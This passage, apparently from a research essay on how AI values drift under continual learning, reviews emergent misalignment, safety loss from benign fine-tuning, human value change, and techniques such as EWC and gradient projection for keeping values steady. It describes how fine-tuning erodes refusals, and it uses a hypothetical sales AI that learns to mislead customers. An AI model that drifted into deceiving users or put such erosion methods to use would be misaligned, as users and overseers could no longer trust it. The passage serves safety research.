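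Control experiments help explain this effect. Training on secure code did not produce it, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class. So the model apparently learned something about the kind of assistant that would give insecure code to a user who hadn't asked for it. Other researchers found that training on such examples strengthens an internal feature for a "toxic persona". A smaller amount of later training on harmless examples noticeably reduces the effect.

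Harmless training data can also make a model less safe, especially when one task follows another. In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) fine-tuned two chat models on medicine, then law, then programming, with 5,000 examples of each. Their safety score averages refusal of harmful requests, truthfulness and lack of bias. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used general instructions, mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension as training data, and measured how often harmful requests succeeded.

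| Study | Model | Measure | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guo and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | Safety score (higher is safer) | 91.4 | 43.6 |
| Guo and colleagues | Mistral-7B | Safety score (higher is safer) | 88.7 | 39.2 |
| Bach and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Harmful requests that succeed (lower is safer) | 2.1% | 36.7% (average over the four stages) |
| Bach and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Harmful requests that succeed (lower is safer) | 3.2% | 44.2% (average over the four stages) |

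A newer model, Qwen3-4B, averaged 16.6%. Bach and colleagues put general instructions first to reduce excessive refusals, so they intended some loosening, though hardly this much. In both experiments, countermeasures during training prevented much of the loss.

Other results are milder. Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, trained four models on mathematics or programming and measured 15 traits, including honesty, flattery and the desire for power. Fine-tuning on example answers moved a trait by an average of 4.96 percentage points, while reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers moved it by 1.53. After fine-tuning, 28 of the 60 combinations of model and trait had improved and 30 had worsened. This near-even split is surprising, because one would expect undirected changes to make most traits worse.

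The content of the training data explains part of the variation. In *Safety Offset Learning* (2026), fine-tuning a model on ordinary harmless examples left its harm score almost unchanged, at 1.00 compared with 1.01 before. The researchers then reworded the same requests so that the model tended to refuse them, and trained it to give the original harmless answers. With the wording that triggered the most refusals, the harm score rose to 2.03. Bach and colleagues similarly found that the examples requiring the largest changes to the weights did the most damage. Training on those examples moved models back towards their behaviour before safety training. Under the simple update rule, too, an experience changes a value most when it contradicts that value most.

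### How much of this applies to a brain-like AGI

The numbers from language models don't apply to a brain-like AGI. Developers add safety training to a language model after it has learned from a vast body of text, and fine-tuning partly restores the earlier behaviour. A brain-like AGI would have no such earlier behaviour to restore. Many of the tests also measure refusals, which can fail while much of what produces them remains intact. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) attributes this failure to damage in a mechanism near the model's output that directs harmful requests to a refusal, and argues that this also explains why safety can be recovered.

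Emergent misalignment may depend on the many characters that a language model learns to imitate from human writing. A brain-like AGI might learn about villains without any tendency to become one. But when values depend on shared concepts, a narrow lesson can have wide effects, and that would also be true of a brain-like value function.

Damage to values could be worse in a brain-like AGI than in a language model. A commenter on Clymer and colleagues' essay observed that damage to a language model's fine-tuning mostly brings back the underlying model, which would probably behave badly but incoherently. If a system had a separate value function, damage there could leave its world model intact, so it would be as competent as before but want something else.

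The reinforcement learning result gives limited reassurance about a system that learns from a sales job, which lacks two safeguards the experiment had. Elcock and colleagues rewarded correct answers to mathematics and programming problems, which are hard to fake, and they used a method that keeps the model close to its starting behaviour.

### Why values might hold, or improve

The strongest reason for optimism is that the reward function would keep working. A brain-like AGI would have its steering subsystem for life, whereas a deployed language model has no built-in source of reward that keeps correcting it. The update rule pulls the AGI's values towards whatever the steering subsystem rewards. Suppose the sales job has lowered the AI's value for honesty to 0.35, and the AI moves to a setting where honesty earns a reward of 1 again. Ten honest answers bring the value back to 0.77. But a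 bad setting would erase a good upbringing just as quickly. This protection therefore depends on a reward function that can distinguish honesty from pleasing half-truths wherever the AI works, and nobody yet knows how to write one.

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* is cautiously optimistic about character training, which aims to give a model a stable personality and values rather than a list of things to refuse. If a model's good motives are deep enough, they may survive both the incentives of its job and its own reflection. Clymer and colleagues add that some of their friends have kept roughly the same values for a decade, and that developers could select AIs whose values drift slowly.

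Preventing an AGI's values from ever changing could also be a mistake. People who extend their concern from neighbours to strangers, or from people to animals, have changed their values, and many would call that moral progress. Developers could instead give an AGI humanlike social and moral drives and accept wherever its learning and reflection led. Byrnes compares this to the way each generation hands the future to the next without knowing what its successors will want. He calls it a cop-out, but also considers it a real option. It would require drives that people were content to trust, and he doesn't think current training methods produce them by default.

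## Sudden value change in humans: conversion, radicalization and brain injury

Humans are the only continual learners whose values researchers have tracked for decades. Most adults' values change slowly, but some people's change abruptly, through a religious conversion, inside an extremist movement, or because injury or disease has damaged the brain. These abrupt changes are useful for thinking about a brain-like AGI because they sometimes indicate which part of a learning system has to change before its values do.

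### How much adults normally change

Psychologists distinguish personality traits from personal values. Traits are a person's usual patterns of thought, feeling and behaviour, which most researchers sum up as the Big Five: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and openness. Values are broad goals that people consider important, such as security, achievement or helping others. Values are closer than traits to what an AGI's value function would represent, but psychologists measure them with questionnaires, and people don't always pursue what they say matters to them.

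Researchers measure stability by testing the same people twice and correlating the scores. A correlation of 1 means everyone kept the same place relative to everyone else, and 0 means the first score doesn't help predict the second. If everyone became more cautious by the same amount, the correlation would still be 1. Careless answers lower the correlation even when nobody has changed.

*The rank-order consistency of personality traits from childhood to old age* (Roberts and DelVecchio, 2000) pooled 152 long-term studies of traits. *Big Five Development From Young Adulthood to Midlife* (Atherton, Sutin and colleagues, 2021) followed 1,110 adults of Mexican origin for 12 years. There is less research on values, and *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* counts only a handful of studies that followed the same adults over time. One of these, *Stability and change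 of basic personal values in early adulthood* (Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues), tested 270 young people three times. *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits* (Lake, Bardi and colleagues, 2024) measured traits and values in a large Australian sample.

| Study | Who and what | Time between tests | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Roberts and DelVecchio | Traits in childhood | 6.7 years | 0.31 |
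| | Traits in the college years | 6.7 years | 0.54 |
| | Traits at age 30 | 6.7 years | 0.64 |
| | Traits at ages 50 to 70 | 6.7 years | about 0.74 |
| Atherton and colleagues | Traits, ages 26 to 65 at the start | up to 12 years | 0.66 to 0.80 |
| Vecchione and colleagues | Values, ages 20 to 28 at the start | 4 years, then 4 more | 0.69, then 0.77 |
| Lake and colleagues | Traits, ages 18 to 75 | 2 years | 0.75 |
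| | Values, ages 18 to 75 | 2 years | 0.55 |

The two figures for values differ partly because they come from different questionnaires. *Personality Stability and Change* (2022), a more recent meta-analysis of traits, found little further rise in stability after age 25.

Lake and colleagues' average for values combines very different results for major and minor ones. They repeatedly showed people five values and asked which was most and which was least important, then estimated the correlation at different levels of importance. For the value placed on wealth, it was 0.25 at the 20th percentile of importance and 0.92 at the 80th. Averaged over all 20 values, it was 0.77 at the 80th percentile, about the same as for traits. So people seem to keep the goals they care about most, while their lesser goals change fairly easily. The researchers suggest that acting on a value strengthens it. Kindness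 and security didn't follow the pattern, perhaps because social norms push everyone to act on them. Only 39% of the people who completed the first values survey remained in the study two years later. They were older and cared less about excitement and power than those who left, so their values may be more stable than the population's.

Small changes can also add up. Harris, Brett and colleagues (2016), in *Personality Stability From Age 14 to Age 77 Years*, traced 174 Scots whose teachers had rated their character in adolescence. Sixty-three years later, the participants and their acquaintances rated it again. In a simple comparison, the earlier and later ratings had no statistically significant relation, though teachers and pensioners may judge character by different standards. Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023), in *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, used two long German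 panels and found that values keep developing in adulthood, but more slowly than before.

Ordinary upheavals change personality little. In *Life events and personality trait change*, Haehner, Krämer and colleagues (2025) analysed ten events, including marriage, divorce, widowhood and job loss, using seven panels with 196,256 people. The average effect on a Big Five trait was 0.05 on a standardized scale. For example, a new job made people slightly more conscientious, and marriage made them slightly less open.

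The reported effects on values are much larger. *Do Values Change After Major Life Events?* (Pop and David, 2026) combined 35 studies and reported an average change of 0.33 standard deviations. The largest change, 0.94 (95% confidence interval 0.62 to 1.25), was in the importance of tradition, conformity and security after war or terrorist attacks. But that estimate comes from three samples, and the same group of values changed by 0.46 with the passage of time alone, more than with education (0.32) or emigration (0.22). The effects were also positive for all four groups of values, although according to the theory behind the questionnaire, opposing values tend to move in opposite directions. If the calculation ignored the direction of each change, random error in people's answers would be enough to produce a positive average. War may well make people care more about security, but these figures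 are not a reliable measure of how much.

We can't use these human cases to predict how an AGI's values would change. Adults keep the same genes and usually much the same surroundings, and their brains become less plastic with age, whereas programmers would choose how fast an AGI learned at every stage of its life.

### Religious conversion

Paloutzian, Richardson and Rambo (1999) reviewed the research in *Religious Conversion and Personality Change* and concluded that conversion affects some levels of personality much more than others. It could profoundly change people's goals, attitudes, behaviour, identity and sense of what life is for. It seemed to have minimal effect on the Big Five or on temperament, although converts often describe a complete transformation. This pattern seemed to hold for both sudden and gradual conversions, and for both traditional religions and new movements. If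 that is right, a person can acquire very different wants while keeping the same underlying temperament. Paloutzian and colleagues warned, though, that most of the evidence relied on memory or compared different people at a single time.

Relying on converts' memories is a serious problem. In *Personality change following religious conversion*, Halama and Lačná (2011) asked 60 Slovak converts to rate themselves as they were at the time and as they had been before converting. The converts recalled having been more neurotic, less agreeable, less conscientious and less extraverted, and said that their lives had become far more meaningful. Someone who had known each convert throughout also rated them. How much change people perceived was partly related to how religious they were, so Halama and Lačná suspected biased recall. A believer who expects faith to improve people may well remember the convert's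 earlier personality as worse than it was. *Does growth require suffering?* (2019), a meta-analysis of growth after major life events, describes the same weakness in any method that asks people afterwards how they have changed.

A prospective study avoids this by testing people before anyone knows who will convert. Hui, Cheung and colleagues followed 455 non-Christian Chinese people, mostly young adults, for three years in *In Search of the Psychological Antecedents and Consequences of Christian Conversion*, and 46 of them became Protestants. They compared the converts with 92 people who were Christian throughout and 92 who remained non-Christian, matched for age, sex, education and income. The converts' personalities changed no differently from those of the other groups, but their values did. Tradition and benevolence became more important to them, and achievement became less so. Conformity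 also became less important, which is odd because Christians generally value it more. The researchers speculate that joining a religious minority takes some willingness to stand out. The converts' stress and anxiety also fell more than the other groups' did.

The belief that only one religion can be true predicted who would convert. It multiplied the odds by about 19, though that figure is imprecise because there were only 46 converts. No trait or value measured beforehand predicted conversion. In this case, a belief about the world came first and the change in values followed.

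The shifts in values were modest. Differences between the groups in how they changed accounted for roughly 4% to 6% of the remaining variation in each affected value. The largest difference was in tradition, but this result deserves little weight because the questionnaire's reliability for tradition was only 0.35, and researchers usually want at least 0.7. The converts had also started out more anxious than the non-believers, and unusually anxious people tend to become less anxious over time anyway.

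A larger study, *Psychological change before and after religious conversion and deconversion* (Bleidorn, Lenhausen and colleagues, 2024), found even less change. It used 11 waves of a Dutch panel of about 20,000 people, of whom 181 joined Christianity and 450 left it. As conversion approached, people prayed more and attended more services, but their belief in God did not increase. This might mean that some people are drawn to a congregation before they accept its doctrine. Their emotional stability, extraversion and agreeableness declined slightly at the time of conversion, contrary to what the researchers expected, and their well-being did not change. People who left became slightly less agreeable, conscientious and open. Leaving is also not simply conversion in reverse. The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, reports on research in which some people became less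 anxious after losing their faith and others did not.

Paloutzian and colleagues therefore appear to have been right about basic traits, but studies that don't rely on memory give only modest support for a profound change in goals. A few converts may still have changed profoundly. An average would hide them, especially in a study that counts anyone who ticks a different box as a convert, because it will include many mild cases. Hui and colleagues looked for large individual changes in personality and general beliefs and found them no more often among converts than among the others, but they didn't report the same check for values.

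### Need, narrative and network

Radicalization looks like a harder case, because some people who had ordinary lives come to want to kill strangers and die doing it. In *The Psychology of Radicalization and Deradicalization*, Kruglanski, Gelfand and colleagues (2014) explain it as a loss of balance between goals. Most people want respect, but they also want to stay alive, look after their families and avoid hurting others, and these goals restrain one another. In a radicalized person, one goal has become so dominant that the others matter little. A former member of the suicide squads of the Tamil Tigers, who fought for a separate state in Sri Lanka, told the researchers, "I had no value for my life."

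The account has three parts, which psychologists now call need, narrative and network. The need is for personal significance, the wish to matter and be respected. Everyone has this need, but it dominates behaviour only when something arouses it, which humiliation or loss can do. Hanadi Jaradat, a Palestinian lawyer, had lost her fiancé, her brother and a cousin to Israeli forces before she killed 21 people in a restaurant in Haifa in 2003. The threat of losing respect can also be enough. Japanese kamikaze pilots wrote letters suggesting that they didn't want to die but could not face the shame that refusal would bring on their families. For other people, the need is aroused by a chance to become a hero.

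The narrative is an ideology that presents violence as the way to gain significance. Without such an ideology, a humiliated person might just as well seek significance by training for a marathon or studying law. The network is the group that shares the ideology and gives its members respect. The Tamil Tigers reportedly gave each suicide attacker a dinner with their leader, or one of his lieutenants, before the mission.

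This account requires no new basic drive. The need for significance, which would belong to the steering subsystem or close to it, stays the same throughout. The narrative changes the world model by adding a belief about how to earn respect, and the network changes which actions the person's surroundings reward. The sales AI that learned to be slightly misleading changed in much the same way.

Surveys of detainees offer some support. START's *Countering Jihadist Ideology among Detainees* reports that among detained Tamil Tigers, support for armed struggle was stronger in people who had been more deeply embedded in the organization and in people with a high need for closure, meaning a wish for firm answers and a dislike of ambiguity. But a survey of people already in custody cannot establish whether these factors came before the support for armed struggle, and it leaves out everyone who suffered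 the same humiliations but never joined.

One weakness of the theory is its breadth. Kruglanski and colleagues treat revenge, honour, loyalty to a leader and even feminism as forms of the quest for significance. Loss, threatened loss and possible gain can all arouse that quest, so it is hard to imagine a recruit who would count against the theory. They explain that few people in the same circumstances turn to violence because only a few become committed enough to set their other needs aside, but this mostly restates the question.

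The psychologists Clark McCauley and Sophia Moskalenko object to putting opinions and actions on one scale, which Kruglanski and colleagues do when they regard a sympathizer as a less radicalized version of a bomber. McCauley and Moskalenko point out that the great majority of people with extreme opinions never act on them, and that some people join violent groups for friends, money or excitement without holding the opinions first. In those cases, people's behaviour is poor evidence that their values have changed.

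Brain imaging has added little so far. Gregory Berns and colleagues (2012) offered people real money to sign away statements about their own values. The statements they refused to sell at any price were associated with more activity in brain regions that other studies had linked to retrieving rules, which suggests that people don't decide about such "sacred" values by weighing gains and losses. Clara Pretus and colleagues (2018) scanned 38 young men of Moroccan origin in Barcelona after a computer ball game in which the other players excluded some of them. In the excluded men, issues they had not considered sacred produced brain activity more like that for sacred ones, and the men said they were more willing to fight and die for those issues. This fits the idea that social rejection hardens values. But the sample was small, the brain regions involved do many other things, and saying in a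 laboratory that one would die for a cause is weak evidence that one would do it.

### Can a programme reverse it?

If people turn to violence to feel significant, giving them another way to feel significant should weaken their attachment to violence. The best-known test of this idea is Sri Lanka's programme for captured Tamil Tigers after their defeat in 2009. According to the McCain Institute, the programme combined education, vocational training, and psychological and social support.

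*Deradicalizing Detained Terrorists* (Webber, Chernikova and colleagues, 2018) evaluated the programme in what the researchers present as the first empirical assessment of its kind. They surveyed detainees repeatedly, comparing those in the full programme with those in a minimal version. After a year, extremism had fallen significantly among detainees who had sustained ways of earning significance. Pacific Standard's *Deradicalizing Terrorists Can Work* quotes the finding that extremism kept falling with full rehabilitation. Detainees who felt less insignificant also supported extremism less and were less nostalgic for their time in the group. In a second survey, former detainees expressed less extremism than other Tamils in the same communities.

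This is what the theory predicts, but there are other explanations. The Sri Lankan authorities didn't assign people to the two versions at random. Detainees whose captors decide when they go home have an obvious reason to give reassuring answers, as do former detainees who expect continued surveillance. *Confronting the Truth about Sri Lanka's Post-war 'Rehabilitation' Program*, published by the Tamil advocacy organization Ilankai Tamil Sangam, says that detainees suffered horrors in the programme and that it reinforced the grievances behind the war. The Tigers had also lost the war, their leader was dead and their organization was destroyed, so the network was gone regardless of what the classes achieved.

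XCEPT (2022), a research programme on conflict, rated the Sri Lankan scheme the most effective of those it reviewed, but described severe limits in the evidence for all of them. Horgan and Braddock (2010), in *Rehabilitating the Terrorists*, found no agreement even on what counts as success. A former fighter who keeps the old beliefs but never picks up a weapon again has changed in behaviour but perhaps not in values. That may be good enough for a prison service, but it would be less reassuring in an AGI, which might find new opportunities to act on its unchanged values.

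### Phineas Gage and damage to the frontal lobes

In conversion and radicalization, new experiences act on a healthy brain. With injury and disease, the learning system itself changes.

The most famous case of personality change after brain injury, that of Phineas Gage, is also one of the least reliable. Gage was a railway construction foreman in Vermont who survived an explosion in September 1848 that drove an iron rod more than a metre long through his head. Twenty years later his doctor, John Harlow, wrote that an efficient and well-balanced man had become fitful, profane and unable to stick to a plan, and that his friends said he was "no longer Gage". The psychologist and historian Malcolm Macmillan checked the original records and found very little first-hand evidence about Gage's character. He also found a good deal that contradicts the textbook story, based on Harlow's account, that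 Gage became a drifter who never held a proper job again. Gage spent about seven years driving stagecoaches in Chile, a job that takes punctuality, skill with horses and patience with passengers. He died in 1860 after a series of seizures. Macmillan thinks Gage recovered much of his social ability, so the change Harlow described may have lasted only a few years. Nobody examined his brain after he died, so researchers have had to infer the damage from his skull.

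Modern patients are better evidence. Many have damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the frontal lobes, above the eyes. In 1985 Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described patient EVR, an accountant who lost much of this region at 35 when surgeons removed a tumour. His intelligence stayed well above average, and he could reason sensibly about social problems in the laboratory. But in his own life he went bankrupt in a reckless business venture, lost several jobs, divorced twice, and could spend hours choosing a restaurant.

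Antoine Bechara and colleagues (1996) measured how much patients with this damage and healthy people sweated while drawing cards from several decks, some of which paid large wins but lost money overall. The patients reacted to wins and losses as healthy people did. But healthy people also began to sweat before they reached for a bad deck, and the patients did not. The patients' response to reward was apparently intact, but they lacked the learned prediction of it.

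The bad decks pay well at first, so a player has to unlearn an early preference. When Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah (2005) reordered the cards so that the losses appeared early, patients chose about as well as healthy people. The damage may therefore impair patients' ability to revise a value rather than their ability to forecast. Both explanations place the problem in the value function, not in the reward signals.

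The same injury has worse effects early in life. Steven Anderson and colleagues (1999) described two adults who had suffered prefrontal damage before they were 16 months old. Both grew up in stable homes with siblings who behaved normally, yet they lied, stole and showed little remorse. Patients injured as adults can usually still explain why an act is wrong, but these two reasoned about moral problems little better than young children. The most likely explanation is that an adult has already learned a great deal about right and wrong, some of it stored elsewhere in the brain, while an infant with this damage never learns it properly. Two cases are too few to rule out other causes, although later work on a larger group with early damage also found unusually self-serving moral judgements.

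### Dementia and a tumour that came back

Frontotemporal dementia destroys parts of the frontal and temporal lobes, often in middle age. In its behavioural form, the first sign may be a change of character rather than forgetfulness. Madeleine Liljegren and colleagues (2015) searched the records of 2,397 patients at a memory clinic and found criminal behaviour that had begun during the illness in 37% of those with the behavioural form and 8% of those with Alzheimer's disease. The offences included theft, traffic violations and unwanted sexual advances. Families may be quicker to take someone to a specialist after trouble with the police, so the true rate could be lower, but this is unlikely to explain the whole difference between the two diseases.

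Mario Mendez and colleagues (2005) interviewed such patients and found that they knew their acts were wrong. They claimed to feel remorse but didn't act on it or show concern for the consequences. So moral knowledge can survive in the world model after it has stopped influencing what a person does. Wants unrelated to crime can also change. Bruce Miller and colleagues (2001) reported that 7 of 72 patients had a dramatic change of self, in areas such as politics, religion or taste in clothes.

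Dementia gets steadily worse, so doctors cannot remove its cause to see whether the old character returns. Jeffrey Burns and Russell Swerdlow (2003) described a case in which the cause was a tumour that surgeons could remove. A 40-year-old teacher began secretly collecting child pornography and made sexual advances to his young stepdaughter, and a court convicted him. The night before his sentencing he went to hospital with a headache, and a scan showed a large tumour pressing on his right orbitofrontal cortex, the part of the frontal lobe just above the eye. The urges disappeared after surgeons removed the tumour, and he returned home about seven months later. Then the headaches came back and he began collecting pornography again. The tumour had regrown, and a second operation ended the behaviour again.

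The behaviour twice followed the tumour's growth and twice stopped after its removal, so the link is probably not a coincidence. The tumour may have created a new desire, or it may have weakened the man's restraint on one he had never acted on or admitted to. A single case report cannot show which. He knew that his behaviour was wrong and tried to hide it, and he had been interested in pornography since adolescence, though by his account not in children. Most people with tumours in this region never behave this way.

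### Gambling on dopamine drugs

Parkinson's disease kills cells that make dopamine, a chemical messenger that the brain uses in movement and in learning from reward. Some patients who had never had a problem with gambling began to gamble compulsively after they started taking dopamine agonists, drugs that imitate dopamine. M. Leann Dodd and colleagues (2005) described 11 such patients, and in all 8 they could follow up, the gambling stopped after doctors reduced or withdrew the drug.

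Two larger studies report rates of impulse disorders among patients who did and did not take agonists. Daniel Weintraub and colleagues (2010) assessed 3,090 patients once, and Jean-Christophe Corvol and colleagues (2018) followed 411 for up to five years. "Any impulse disorder" covers compulsive gambling, shopping, eating and sexual behaviour.

| Study | Measure | On an agonist | Not on an agonist |
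| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weintraub and colleagues | Problem gambling at the time of the study | 6.4% | 2.3% |
| Weintraub and colleagues | Any impulse disorder at the time of the study | 17.1% | 6.9% |
| Corvol and colleagues | Any impulse disorder within five years | 51.5% | 12.4% |

The drug is a much better explanation for these compulsions than Parkinson's disease itself. Newly diagnosed patients who have not begun treatment have about the same rates as healthy people, and some people who take agonists for restless legs develop the same compulsions without having Parkinson's. The drug may not account for the whole gap, because doctors prescribe agonists more often to younger patients, who are more prone to these disorders even without it.

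Many neuroscientists think that bursts and dips of dopamine represent something like the surprise term, *r* − *V*, in the rule for updating values. A win that exceeds expectations produces a burst, and a disappointing loss produces a dip. An agonist keeps stimulating dopamine receptors during the dip, so a person taking one may learn less from the loss than they should. Michael Frank, Lauren Seeberger and Randall O'Reilly (2004) found evidence for this in a learning task. Parkinson's patients off their medication learned better from bad outcomes than from good ones, while patients on medication learned better from good ones. Most of the patients took levodopa, which the brain turns into dopamine, so the result applies to agonists only by analogy.

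A small calculation illustrates how strong the effect could be. Suppose a bet wins 1 with probability 0.4 and loses 1 with probability 0.6. Under the ordinary rule, its learned value settles where the average upward and downward corrections cancel:

0.4 × (1 − *V*) = 0.6 × (*V* + 1), so *V* = −0.2

This is the bet's true average, and a person who has learned it will stay away. Now suppose the drug halves every downward correction:

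0.4 × (1 − *V*) = ½ × 0.6 × (*V* + 1), so *V* ≈ +0.14

The bet still loses money, and the gambler may know the odds, but the bet now feels worth taking. The real mechanism is surely more complicated. Agonists may also make a possible win more enticing at the moment of choice, without any learning. Corvol and colleagues found that the compulsions faded gradually after patients stopped taking the drug. This fits the slow unlearning of a mistaken value, but it doesn't rule out the other explanation.

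### Sorting the cases by what changed

A person's wants can change because of new experiences, because something alters the learned values directly, or because the signals that teach those values change. The table shows where each change most likely began.

| Case | Where the change probably began | Main doubt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Religious conversion | Experiences: new beliefs and a new community | Average changes in values are small |
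| Radicalization | Experiences: humiliation, an ideology, and a group that rewards violence | Some people act without having changed their values |
| Ventromedial damage in adulthood | Learned values: storing, using or revising them | The region may also restrain impulses |
| Ventromedial damage in infancy | The ability to learn social and moral values | Very few patients |
| Frontotemporal dementia | Learned values, and probably reward signals | The disease spreads through many regions |
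| Orbitofrontal tumour | Learned values or restraint | One patient, with an uncertain earlier history |
| Dopamine agonists | The signals that teach values | The drug may also act at the moment of choice |

The boundaries are blurry because the brain doesn't keep these functions separate. Frontotemporal dementia is the clearest example. Many patients develop a craving for sweet food, and the disease can shrink the hypothalamus, which is part of the steering subsystem in Byrnes's scheme. A patient who steals sweets may therefore find sugar more rewarding, be less averse to stealing, or both. Converts and recruits are also hard to classify, because friends, approval and a sense of purpose are both experiences and rewards.

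Selection biases case reports and long-term panel studies in opposite directions. Doctors publish cases in which a patient's character collapses after a brain injury, but seldom those in which a similar injury leaves it unchanged. Case reports can therefore show that a change is possible, but not how often it happens. Panel studies probably make adult values look steadier than they are, because people who join an armed group, go to prison or develop dementia tend to stop filling in questionnaires.

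The dopamine case has the most direct counterpart in a brain-like AGI. A fault that weakened the signal for disappointing outcomes could make the system favor bets that lose on average, even if its reward function code and its beliefs about the odds were still correct. Developers who checked only that code and those beliefs would miss the fault.

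## Holding values steady while knowledge keeps growing

Developers who want an AGI to keep learning without its values drifting could let its world model learn fast and its value function learn slowly, or not at all. This looks feasible because the two learn from different things. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes points out that someone who hears that Kampala is the capital of Uganda gains a new belief but keeps the same desires. He thinks an AGI must keep learning how the world works to get anything important done, but that stopping value learning would be less unreasonable, at least in some situations. Stopping it might make the AGI less capable, since the value function also learns useful habits. Developers could let those habits keep forming as long as they stayed too weak to override the values that matter.

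The mildest way to hold values steady is to slow value learning. In the earlier sales example, the learning rate α was 0.1, and ten unrewarded honest answers cut the value of honesty from 1 to 0.35. With α = 0.001, ten such answers would leave it at 0.99, but a thousand would reduce it to 0.37. An AI that spoke to 200 customers a day would reach 0.37 in five days. A low learning rate also slows the correction of any value that was wrong from the start.

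### Freezing the value function

Setting α to zero would stop this decline, but it would not stop changes in what the system wants, because the value function scores the world model's concepts, and those concepts would keep changing.

Suppose the world model represents each concept as a point with two coordinates, and the frozen value function has weights (1, 0), so a concept's score is its first coordinate. Honesty starts at (1, 0) and scores 1. Further learning then rotates the concepts by 60 degrees, which moves honesty to (cos 60°, sin 60°), or about (0.5, 0.87), and lowers its score to 0.5. The AI now values honesty half as much, even though it has learned nothing bad about it.

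The same rotation can reverse a preference:

| Concept | Position before | Score before | Position after | Score after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honesty | (1, 0) | 1 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 |
| Pleasing the customer | (0.5, −0.87) | 0.5 | (1, 0) | 1 |

Real representations have thousands of dimensions and would seldom rotate this neatly. But a world model learns by correcting its predictions, and those can be just as good after a rotation if its other parts adjust. Correcting prediction errors therefore does not, by itself, keep the representation of honesty in the direction that the value function responds to.

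Carl Schoonover and colleagues (2021) recorded neurons in the smell cortex of mice for weeks. They trained a simple classifier on the first day to identify odours from the neurons' activity, and after 32 days it performed close to chance. The neurons still distinguished the odours, but with different patterns of activity. Any other part of the brain that relied on those patterns would have had to keep adjusting too.

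Developers could try to update the value function as the AI's concepts change. If its concept of honesty has only rotated, familiar examples will show the new position. The update is harder if the concept has split, as when an AI starts with one idea of honesty and later distinguishes between avoiding false statements, volunteering relevant facts and leaving no false impressions. The old score for honesty doesn't determine how much value each should now have.

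### Penalizing changes to important weights

A less drastic method leaves every weight free to change but makes some changes expensive. James Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced the best-known version, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), in 2017. While a network learns something new, it minimizes

*L*(θ) = *L*ₙₑᵥᵥ(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ *F*ᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ\*)²

Here *L*ₙₑᵥᵥ is the error on the new task, θᵢ is the current value of weight *i*, and θᵢ\* is its value when the old learning ended. *F*ᵢ is the weight's Fisher information, which estimates how sensitive the old behaviour is to that weight. The number λ sets how much the old behaviour matters relative to the new task. In effect, a spring pulls each weight back towards its old value, and important weights have stiffer springs.

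*Alignment-Preserving Fine-Tuning via Fisher-Guided Decomposition and Riemannian-Geodesic Collision Regularization* (Das, Borah and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this kind of penalty with two weights whose sensitivities are 9 and 1. If λ is 2, the penalty for moving a weight by 0.1 is 0.09 for the first and 0.01 for the second, so training will mostly change the second weight. The paper's method applies such a penalty to the part of each update that most affects refusals, adds several other constraints, and reduces the loss of alignment by up to 50% on safety tests.

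Plain EWC has done less well. In Bach and colleagues' four-stage experiment, it cut the average success rate of harmful requests from 36.7% to 17.4% on Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 44.2% to 40.2% on Llama-3.1-8B. A more varied set of attacks succeeded slightly more often against the Llama model with EWC (31.0%) than without it (27.8%). One possible reason is that EWC normally protects the weights that matter for earlier tasks, and these may not be the ones that matter for safety.

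The formula also treats each weight separately, even though several small changes can together do damage that none would do alone. And it measures sensitivity only once, at the old weights. Springer and colleagues argue that the sensitive directions change during training, so the springs end up holding the wrong weights in place. In a brain-like AGI, stiff springs on the world model would slow the learning that developers wanted to keep fast. Springs on the value function alone would not protect it from changes in the concepts it relies on.

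### Gradient projection

Gradient projection removes the harmful part of an update before applying it. The gradient *g* lists how strongly each weight affects the error on the new task, and ordinary training moves the weights in the opposite direction. If the columns of a matrix *U* are the directions to protect, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others, the corrected gradient is

*g̃* = *g* − *U*(*U*ᵀ*g*)

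If the gradient is (3, 4) and the one protected direction is (1, 0), the corrected gradient is (0, 4). The network still learns, but a small step no longer moves it in the protected direction.

The guarantee holds only for small steps, and only while *U* is up to date. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much updating matters in the reverse problem, protecting a model's general abilities during safety training. The original model answered 3.33% of a set of hard factual questions correctly, and safety training cut this to 1.57%. With projection, the score was 3.35% when *U* was recalculated every five steps, but 1.50% when it was never recalculated. Without updates, then, projection did not help on this test, although the model did slightly better on a broader test of knowledge.

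This fits Springer and colleagues' prediction that a fixed projection will fail as the sensitive directions turn. Their experiments support only part of the theory. They found that sensitivity to safety-related changes is concentrated in a few directions, but they didn't test how fast the damage grows.

### Why "safety weights" are hard to separate

Both EWC and projection would work best if safety had its own part of the network. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for such a part in five open models. They compared each model's weights before and after alignment training and found the directions in which the weights had changed most. They then fine-tuned the models on either mathematics or harmful answers, and kept only the part of each update that lay in those directions. This preserved more of the gain in mathematics than keeping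 random directions did, but it also preserved more of the harm. Any training seemed to have a large effect in those directions.

They also fine-tuned models on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful examples, then tried to undo the harm by removing the part of the update that lay in the supposed safety directions. The models became less harmful but also worse at mathematics. Removing random directions reduced harm about as much and reduced mathematical performance less.

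This result is compatible with the evidence that a few directions matter a great deal for safety, because those directions can also support other behavior. Honesty and deception, for example, share most of their mechanisms, since both require a model of what the other person believes.

The choice of coordinates for describing the weights also matters. In *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, Kim, Won and colleagues (2026) froze the weights of Llama-2-7B that seemed most important for safety and then fine-tuned the rest. In a second version, they first changed the coordinates, much as one can turn a map so that a diagonal line runs along one axis and needs only one number to describe it instead of two. They used the model's activity during safe refusals to find coordinates in which safety depended on fewer numbers, and froze the most important of those.

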